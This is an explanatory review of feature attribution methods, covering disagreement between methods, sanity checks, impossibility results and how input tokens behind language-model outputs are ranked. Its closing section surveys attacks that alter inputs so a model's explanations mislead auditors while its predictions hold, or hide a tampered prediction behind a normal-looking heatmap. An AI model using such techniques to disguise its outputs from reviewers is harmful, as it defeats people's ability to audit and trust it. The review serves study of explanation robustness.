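D'Amicantonio and Bondarev used a similar control on six systems that detect unusual events in surveillance video. Their method describes each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, then rebuilds the detector's input with parts of the graph missing. Removing the outcomes and the events leading to them changed every detector's score far more than removing the same number of random entries. Both removals changed the input by about the same amount, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. However, the difference disappeared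 when they trained the graph model without a goal that made it sensitive to such removals, so the result depends on that model as well as on the detectors.

A failed test can count against a ranking, but a failed deletion test isn't enough by itself, because deletion can miss a duplicated feature such as B in h. If the top-ranked features do no better than a matched control in either deletion or insertion, and this holds across several different fills, the model's behaviour gives no reason to rank them first.

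## Is there one correct ranking when methods or models disagree?

Removal tests can provide evidence against a ranking, but several rankings of the same features may pass them. Some of these rankings differ because the methods measure different things, and others because the data don't determine which of two features a model should use.

### How much methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that methods disagreed if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought scores from different methods can't be compared, since LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of a prediction.

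Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal. One gives age a score of 5, income −3, debts 1 and savings −0.5. The other gives age −4, savings −2, income −1 and debts 0.5. If the features are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, the measures are:

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top three features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
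| Rank agreement | share in the same position in both lists | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | match between the full orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. They increased the number of samples until the scores hardly changed, so random sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. One of the models was a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. For this model, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants.

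The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected because only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (3, 10). Both rankings are correct. The gradient shows which feature changes the output more per unit, and the product shows which one added more compared with zero.

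Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures, but this means little with only seven features, because the top fives of two random rankings would share 71 per cent of their features on average. Disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 features, where fewer matches occur by chance.

One comparison of attribution methods covered each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text, for a network that sorts news by topic. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10 per cent of the time. Two random orders would match about 2 per cent of the time.

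For images, how closely two methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0 per cent. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory, was newer, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a model may use inputs that people wouldn't expect, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting".

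Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Scrambling the model's weights

One way to narrow the choice is to reject methods whose scores hardly depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks:

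- Weights: replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compare each new map with the original.
- Labels: shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network.

If a map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which produces sharp pictures. It failed the weight check because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, the maps from the trained and random versions were almost indistinguishable. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Plain gradients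 and Grad-CAM passed both checks.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In their maps of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. The absolute values of the scores still correlated with the original ones, but the rank correlation for the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies by the input. Black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background still looks like a digit in the map. If the software shows the sizes of the scores without their signs, the map can look plausible even for a network that has learned nothing.

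Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these results partly reflect the choice of pictures. If a photograph contains one centred object, a trained network and one with random weights may both respond mainly to that object. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks.

They therefore built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Before the model was trained on this task, the maps covered both photographs. Afterwards, the maps from guided backpropagation and plain gradients covered only the relevant one.

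This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, although it rests on looking at example maps. But the X-ray map still fails to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method has to depend on the model but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate existing methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two other problems. One is that random noise gets close to the best possible score on the weight check, although it contains no information about the model. This is because a common measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

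The other problem is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that copy activity past a scrambled layer. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the class scores before and after scrambling a layer remained clearly correlated.

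Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in a removal test, despite doing worse on the weight check. This result is weak support because removal tests have their own faults, and several of the researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation. Their argument about the lower layers is sound without it, but that argument doesn't apply once every layer is random, and the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even then.

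Researchers still use the weight check to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the model's weights were randomized, and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model uses. However, random noise would also have passed this check. The check can expose a map that ignores the model, but it can't show which of two rankings that both depend on the model is right.

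### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Users often ask how a model's output would change if one feature changed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the attractive axioms satisfied by Shapley values and Integrated Gradients don't guarantee an answer, even though these may make the two methods seem the best candidates for a correct ranking.

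The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

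The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image or a training set usually does. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with interventional replacement are both complete and linear.

The theorem treats the user's decision as a statistical test. Suppose the user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers "falls" when it does fall, taken for the falling model on which the user does worst. Specificity is the same for "rises" and the rising models. Whatever rule the user follows,

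sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

Two models with one feature t show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

rising: F(t) = max(0, t − 1)
falling: F(t) = min(2t, 3 − t)

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both. But near t = 2 the slope is 1 in the rising model and −1 in the falling one. Since the scores are equal, any rule based only on them returns "falls" with the same probability p for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Adding functions of other features to the models doesn't change this, because linearity keeps the score for t the same.

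In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input and change the slope of a linear piece further away until the feature has whatever score they want. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing it has no effect. They cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

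The plain gradient does distinguish the two models because it measures the slope at the input. It is reliable for small enough changes but can fail for larger ones.

The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a bell curve. For certain baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of these models. With a baseline of zero, the same calculation gives 15 per cent.

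They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of moving a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to random guessing on images.

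The test favours methods that examine the model near the input, because it measures the effects of small changes. The image results concern single pixels, which rarely matter much alone. The experiments are good evidence against using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to predict what a small change will do, but not against using them to divide up the difference between a prediction and its baseline.

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, or if the user has other information that rules out most of the possible models. It also doesn't cover SHAP with conditional replacement, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.

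A user with a well-defined question can often answer it by running the model. In the example above, the output at t = 2.1 is 1.1 for the rising model and 0.9 for the falling one, so one query is enough. It takes more work to find out whether a model responds to any combination of changes in a group of features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect such a response over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation covers responses of at least 1 per cent to feature changes of up to 5 per cent, and assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. By the same formula, five queries would be enough for a single feature, so the number of queries needed grows very quickly with the size of the group.

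### When the data leave the credit undetermined

Rankings can also differ between models that make identical predictions. Suppose a bank's records have two columns, g and z, that always contain the same value, such as an income reported by both the applicant and the employer. Consider the model

F = (1 − c)g + cz.

Since g = z in every record, the prediction is the same for every c, but the gradient is (1 − c, c). With c = 0.2 it is (0.8, 0.2), so g ranks first. With c = 0.8, z ranks first. With c = 3 the gradient is (−2, 3), and g appears to lower the output. For an applicant with g = z = 1 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same pairs as the gradient.

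An engineer can find a particular model's c by running the model on an artificial record in which g and z differ, so each model has a definite ranking. But real records can't show which c is right, because every c fits them equally well.

The random seed can determine c during training. The model's error depends only on the sum of the two weights, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount. Starting weights of 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, and swapping the starting weights swaps the final ones. Because the seed sets the starting weights, it also determines the ranking. A developer could also choose c deliberately. As in the earlier loan example, conditional replacement doesn't reveal this difference, because it gives g and z equal scores for every c.

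In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalise this problem. They claim that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no global ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A global ranking might be based, for example, on the average size of each feature's SHAP scores. A faithful ranking here orders features by how much the model relies on them. A stable one stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed. A complete one orders every pair of features without ties, which is unrelated to scores adding up.

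The example with g and z is enough to make the argument, because the correct ranking puts g first for the model with c = 0.2 and z first for the model with c = 0.8. A fixed order is wrong for one of the models, a ranking that changes with the model isn't stable, and a ranking that ties g and z isn't complete.

The proof assumes only that retraining can produce good models that rely on the features in opposite orders. The claim's practical importance depends on how often this happens. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. However, their statement that ranking a collinear pair is a coin flip is too broad. It fits interchangeable features, like g and z, but if one of two correlated features predicts the outcome better, it should rank first in most retrained models, given enough data.

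Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features are too close to separate. They say this reduces the rate of reversed rankings to below 1 per cent. But the average describes a group of models, and a bank uses only one of them. If c = 0.2 in the bank's model, that model relies more heavily on g, which a reported tie would not show.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer. This confirms that their results follow from the stated axioms, but not that trained models satisfy those axioms. They misdescribe a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Their central argument is short enough to check by hand, but their survey and remedy need independent confirmation.

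### Why agreement is weak evidence

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement among several methods is a good reason to trust a ranking. They used film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The features were patterns in the model's internal activity rather than words. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into thousands of separate patterns.

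The researchers trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive, then applied the attribution methods to the classifiers. To measure each feature's real effect, they increased its activity inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the gap between the model's next-word scores for "wonderful" and "awful".

With a small neural network classifier and 116 features, the rank correlations between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The methods' correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of them predicted the direction of the effects better than chance.

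With a linear classifier, the three methods gave identical scores because their formulas become the same. But these scores had a correlation of just 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction.

The methods may have been right about the classifiers despite the low correlations. Their scores explained the classifiers, but the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output, and GPT-2 may use the features differently. The experiment also covers only one small language model and one task. Even so, it is a reason to measure effects rather than rely on agreement.

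Developers can also produce agreement through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different attribution methods give more similar explanations, and lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. High agreement on such a model partly reflects the developer's choice, so it is weak evidence that the shared ranking is correct.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods work differently. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide patches of an image and fit a linear model to the resulting outputs, so a poor choice of fill for the hidden patches can distort both rankings in the same way. Their correlation of 0.90 on images is therefore weaker evidence than the same correlation between LIME and a gradient method would be.

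## How are the input tokens behind a language model's output ranked?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one, and that token is added to the input for the next step. A 50-token answer therefore takes 50 predictions, and the user has to decide which of them the attribution should explain.

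### Choosing the output to explain

The target can be a single token, a sentence or the whole answer. The usual score is the log-probability of the text that the model actually wrote. For a whole answer, this is

log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. A removal method deletes part of the prompt and measures how far this sum falls. It keeps the original answer fixed instead of generating a new one, because two different texts would be hard to compare. But the sum can also fall for a trivial reason. Without a certain sentence, the model might state the same fact in other words, which makes the original wording less probable.

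Suppose a model answers the six-word prompt "The opposite of very hot is" with "very cold". This table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms, and it omits three words that have little effect.

| Word removed | P("very") | P("cold" after "very") | Drop for "cold" | Drop for "very cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "opposite" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| "very" in the prompt | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.91 |
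| "hot" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| "very" in the answer | (not an input) | 0.45 | 0.69 | (part of the answer) |

For the token "cold", "hot" ranks first and the "very" in the prompt scores 0. For the whole answer, the "very" in the prompt ranks first, because without it the model would hardly ever begin its answer with "very". Both rankings are correct. The "very" in the answer is an output of the first step and an input to the second, so it can receive credit for "cold" but not for the whole answer.

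Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, warns that crediting generated tokens doesn't show that the prompt didn't matter. In his example, a model's summary of a document contains a false statement. An attribution for that statement highlights the preceding words of the summary, and a developer concludes that the document played no part. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer would have to hold those preceding words fixed and score only the document.

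One experiment measured how much credit generated tokens receive by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The generated tokens received 29 per cent of the total credit, the question 25 per cent and the general instructions 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting markers, especially the one that opens the text. Keeping the generated tokens fixed, so that they received no credit, also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original.

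The ranking also depends on whether the method explains the output token's probability, its log-probability or its logit, the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A method that removes one input token at a time ranks tokens identically by probability and log-probability, because one always rises with the other. With Integrated Gradients, the two rankings can differ, because the method adds up slopes along a path and taking the logarithm changes how much each part of the path contributes. Nguyen found rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between the three versions.

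Sometimes the user wants to score parts of the generated text itself. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer may want to know which steps led to the conclusion. The steps are then the features and the conclusion is the output.

### Removing passages

ContextCite, introduced in 2024, scores the parts of a text supplied with a question, such as a set of search results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes its procedure, which is like LIME's. The features are parts of the supplied text, such as sentences, and the linear model predicts the probability of the original answer. If two passages both contain the answer, each gets credit because some of the altered copies lack both. B and C get credit for the same reason when LIME explains h = min(1, B + C).

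The procedure needs at least 32 runs of the model for every answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with up to 256. Each run takes less computation than writing an answer, because the model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a known answer in one pass. The user can run the procedure without the model's parameters but needs the probability the model assigns to a chosen text, which many commercial services don't provide.

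### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer a ranking with almost no extra work, because the model already computes them. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which combines information from the preceding tokens. A head's weights add up to 1 and show how much each token contributes to the combination.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights aren't a reliable explanation. According to the summary in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026), they found that the weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the value of attention as an explanation depends on what counts as an explanation and how researchers test it.

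The second finding doesn't show that attention weights rank words incorrectly. If two words carry the same evidence, moving attention from one to the other leaves the output unchanged, even though the original weights may correctly show which word the model used. The weak correlation is also hard to interpret, because gradients have their own faults and different attribution methods often disagree. A stronger objection to ranking words by attention is that the weights describe how a head mixes information, while the output depends on what the rest of the network does with the mixture. A developer can also make the weights misleading by training a model to give little attention to words it still relies on.

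Cohen-Wang and colleagues later reported that attention weights averaged over all heads predict the effects of removal well for some models but poorly for others, including Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore developed AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source, such as a word or a sentence, is

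score = Σ θₕ × (attention that head h gives to the source),

where the sum runs over all heads and θₕ is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each one 32 times, and chose the values that best predicted the changes in the answer's probability. In one example, a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match, the head with the highest coefficient gave most weight to the distances of the kicks. A head with a coefficient near zero focused on apparently unrelated words.

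Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite, with 32 removals per answer, would use as many runs after about 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation for a service that explains many answers from one model. AT2 requires access to the attention weights and separate coefficients for each model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions, using 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how much the log-probability fell after removing the five top-ranked sources, and whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as using many removals to fit a separate linear model to each answer, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. It also worked on the intermediate steps of a reasoning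 model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B.

In another test, the model answered again using only the passages that AT2 ranked highest. Its answers improved on questions that require information from two passages. This shows that the ranking finds useful passages, but not necessarily the ones behind the original answer, since the model may have answered badly because it relied on lower-ranked passages.

### Gradients and curvature

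Gradient methods also apply to language models, with a token's numerical representation as the input. However, Integrated Gradients has a problem with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts. The router can switch experts as the input moves along the path from the baseline, which makes the output jump. The integral leaves out this change because a jump has no slope.

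For OLMoE, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output was 56 per cent with 20 points on the path, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. When Nguyen fixed the choice of experts, the gap shrank from 37 per cent with 50 points to 17 per cent with 200. A ranking can be useful even when the scores fail completeness. With the larger gaps, the ranking still beat a random order for 91 per cent of output tokens in deletion and 78 per cent in insertion.

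Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add curvature, which is how fast the slopes themselves change. Their aim is to detect tokens that matter even though the slope is close to zero. HETA multiplies and adds three quantities:

score = flow × (½ × curvature + ½ × change in the output).

The flow measures how much information can pass from the input token to the target token through the attention heads. The last term is the change in the next-token probabilities when the input token is masked.

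Curvature doesn't solve every case of saturation. At B = C = 1, the slope and curvature of h are both 0, and removing either feature alone has no effect, so HETA would give both features a score of 0. HETA's scores are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word made the output more or less probable.

Pramanik and colleagues report that 1,000 texts of 512 tokens took 455 seconds on a model with 6 billion parameters, or 330 seconds when they approximated the curvature. Masking each token separately would take 512,000 runs of the model, or more than 1,100 a second, so they presumably used a shortcut.

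### Averaging over possible words

Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical prompt. Shilpika and colleagues instead average over all the words that could have stood in its place. Their score for a token is

log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ].

The denominator comes from trying every token in the vocabulary at that position and weighting each resulting probability of the answer by how well the token fits the rest of the prompt. This is, in effect, conditional replacement for text.

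In the invented example, suppose "hot" has a probability of 0.3 given the other words of the prompt, and the alternatives to "hot" give "very cold" an average probability of 0.01. The denominator is then 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.142, so the score for "hot" is log(0.45/0.142) = 1.15, compared with 2.20 when the word is deleted.

The original word is always part of the average, so its score can't exceed −log of its probability given the rest of the prompt. If that probability is 90 per cent, the score is at most 0.11, even if the output depends heavily on the word. This helps explain why, in the experiments of Shilpika and colleagues, tokens with scores near zero were usually easy to guess from context.

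A negative score means that the original answer would have been more probable with other words in that position. In one prompt, the second half of the label "Passage" had a negative score for Llama-3.2-1B, and changing the label to "Sentence" turned a garbled answer into a coherent one. The study covers only seven prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so it demonstrates the method rather than testing it. The method also requires a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt would require a million evaluations.

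### Removal tests for language models

Two widely used tests for language models remove words at random, with probabilities based on their scores, instead of deleting exactly the top-ranked words. They first convert the scores to values between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test then keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, while the comprehensiveness test removes each word with that probability. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

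This makes the result depend on the size of the scores. Suppose two methods rank three words in the same order, but one scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sufficiency test keeps 2.4 words on average for the first method and 0.6 for the second. The first will usually do better because the model receives more of the text.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this effect in film reviews scored with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency of 0.132, while DeepLIFT kept 20 and reached 0.087. On the original test, random scores therefore appeared to explain the model better than DeepLIFT.

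They fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same average share of words. This preserves the order of the words. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and calculate the area under the curve.

Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets: two of film reviews, one of yes/no questions, one of questions about stories and one of biographies. On the sufficiency test, every method beat random scores on average. The best method reached 0.505 on one model, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.365. On the comprehensiveness test, three of the eight methods did worse than random scores on the first model, and two did on the second. The methods generally beat random scores only when the test used a share above one half. Huang and Chan aren't sure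 whether this is because the model needs more context than the smaller shares provide or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead is fragile. On one model it averaged 0.520, against 0.517 for DeepLIFT. On the other it averaged 0.919 against 0.887, but without the dataset of yes/no questions it would fall behind both plain attention and DeepLIFT. They also chose the number of layers to use for each dataset and model by its results on the same tests.

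They ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests as well, removing or adding 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model's decision changed. In deletion a larger area is better, and in insertion a smaller one. These are the averages for Llama on the film reviews and yes/no questions, with the time to explain one film review:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
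| Attention in the last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.31 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 6.45 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.95 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 45.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 | 17.50 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | (not timed) |

Value Zeroing blanks out the model's internal representation of one token at a time. ReAGent replaces tokens with suggestions from a second language model. It barely beat a random ranking, possibly because Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save time. Plain attention did surprisingly well given the criticism of it, and on Mistral it had the best deletion score of any method, 0.302 against 0.238 for a random ranking.

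The main evidence for HETA comes from the uncorrected tests. With GPT-J, an open model, HETA scored 10.3 for comprehensiveness on a dataset of long-range word associations, while no other method scored above 2.1. Huang and Chan didn't include HETA in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of this lead would remain if all the methods kept the same share of words.

### When the answer survives the removal of its source

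A language model can often answer a question from what it learned in training. Suppose a user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is and supplies an article that gives the height as 330 metres. The model might give "330" a probability of 0.95 with the article and 0.90 without it (these numbers are also invented). Removing the article lowers the log-probability by only about 0.05, so the article scores close to zero even if the model copied the number from it.

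This is the same problem as in h = min(1, B + C), with the article as B and memory as C. ContextCite can handle two duplicate passages, but it can't remove memory, because memory is in the model's parameters, not the input. A user could change the number in the article to 340. If the model answers "340", it follows the article when the article and memory conflict, but it may still have relied on memory when the two agreed.

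Earlier parts of the answer can also act as a second source for later parts. In the field goal example, the model first wrote that the shortest kick was 21 yards, then listed kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A method that explains the list keeps the first sentence, which contains "21", in the input, so deleting "21" from the match report may have little effect on the list.

For this reason, a removal score does not reliably show whether a citation is correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that influence an answer from sources that support it. The article about the tower supports the answer whether or not the model needed it. A passage can influence an answer without supporting it, for instance if the model misread it. A reader checking a fact needs a source that supports it, while a developer tracing an error needs to know which source influenced the answer.

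### Training models so that removal is a fair test

Hase and colleagues made removal tests fairer for classifiers by training the classifiers on incomplete texts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, included incomplete texts in the training of Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs.

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked positions over several steps. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. It therefore learns that a mask means it has no information about the token in that position. Madsen and colleagues argue that, after such training, masking a feature no longer creates an off-distribution input.

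The argument is sound in principle. If training masks each token independently, all sets of the same size are equally likely, so masking the top-ranked words is no more unusual than masking any other set of that size. The response to a mask also has a clear meaning, because a perfectly trained model would average over the words that could have been there. Shilpika and colleagues compute this average explicitly, but the model would do it in a single run. The scores would then share that method's limitation of giving little credit to words that are easy to guess from context.

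It is less clear how this training affects a model's overall performance. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the model also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. The approach also doesn't solve the problem of memory, since a model trained this way may answer the question about the tower just as confidently when the article is masked.

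## Can a small change to the input alter the attribution but not the prediction?

Two inputs that look alike to a person and get the same prediction can have very different attributions. An attacker who can edit the input may be able to exploit this. Attribution robustness is how little an attribution changes when someone slightly alters the input or the model.

### What an attacker controls and wants

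*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) divides attacks on explanations by what the attacker controls: the input, the training data, the model, or the whole system that produces the predictions and explanations. An intruder can usually change only the input. A lender that controls the whole system could even compute its explanations from a different, harmless-looking model.

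Some attackers can compute the model's gradients and use them to work out which edits would succeed, while others have to infer this from its outputs. The possible edits are also limited. A change to a photograph has to be too faint to notice, and an intruder can alter only some properties of network traffic.

An attack on an explanation can have three aims:

| Prediction | Attribution | Example |
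|---|---|---|
| stays the same | changes | a detector still raises an alert, but the features beside it suggest a routine software update |
| changes | stays the same | an altered scan gets a false diagnosis, but the heatmap looks as it did before |
| changes | changes | a detector passes a malicious file as safe, and the explanation supports this verdict |

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and found examples of all three. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates the second aim on four datasets. Its attack made classifiers predict a chosen label while the explanation stayed close to the one for the original label. An auditor therefore can't treat a stable, plausible explanation as proof that nobody has tampered with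 the prediction.

The rest of this section is about the first aim, pursued by someone who controls only the input.

### Why a small change can be enough

The model F = A + sin(1000B)/1000 has the gradient (1, cos(1000B)). At B = 0 the gradient is (1, 1), so A and B tie. Moving B to 0.0016 raises the output by only 0.001, but the gradient becomes approximately (1, 0), so B seems irrelevant. At B = 0.0031 the output is almost the same as at B = 0, but the gradient is (1, −1), so B now seems to lower the output.

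The sine term adds a ripple to the model's output that is only 0.001 high, too low to affect most decisions, but as steep as the slope for A. If both 1000s were replaced by a million, the ripple would be a thousand times lower and just as steep, and the gradient would swing over an even shorter distance. Training rewards accurate outputs, so it does little to remove such ripples.

A general bound links the change in the gradient to curvature. Let M be the maximum curvature on the line between two inputs, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient changes per unit of distance. If the inputs are a distance d apart, then

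change in the gradient ≤ M × d,

because the total change is the sum of the changes along the line. In the example M is 1000, so a move of 0.0016 can change the gradient by up to 1.6. The actual change is about 1. The output has a separate bound, the maximum slope times the distance, which is 0.0016 here. A limit on a model's slopes therefore protects its predictions but not its gradients.

The title of Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 paper on neural networks, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, refers to this kind of geometry. A network built from ReLUs is an extreme case because its output consists of straight pieces. The curvature is zero within each piece, but the slope jumps where two pieces meet, so no finite M covers a line that crosses a join. The earlier function h = min(1, B + C) has one such join. With C = 0.5, moving B from 0.4999 to 0.5001 raises the output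 by 0.0001 and changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (0, 0). A deep network has a huge number of joins, and Noppel compares its output to rough terrain with steep edges and valleys. One of the main defences is to train the network to have lower curvature.

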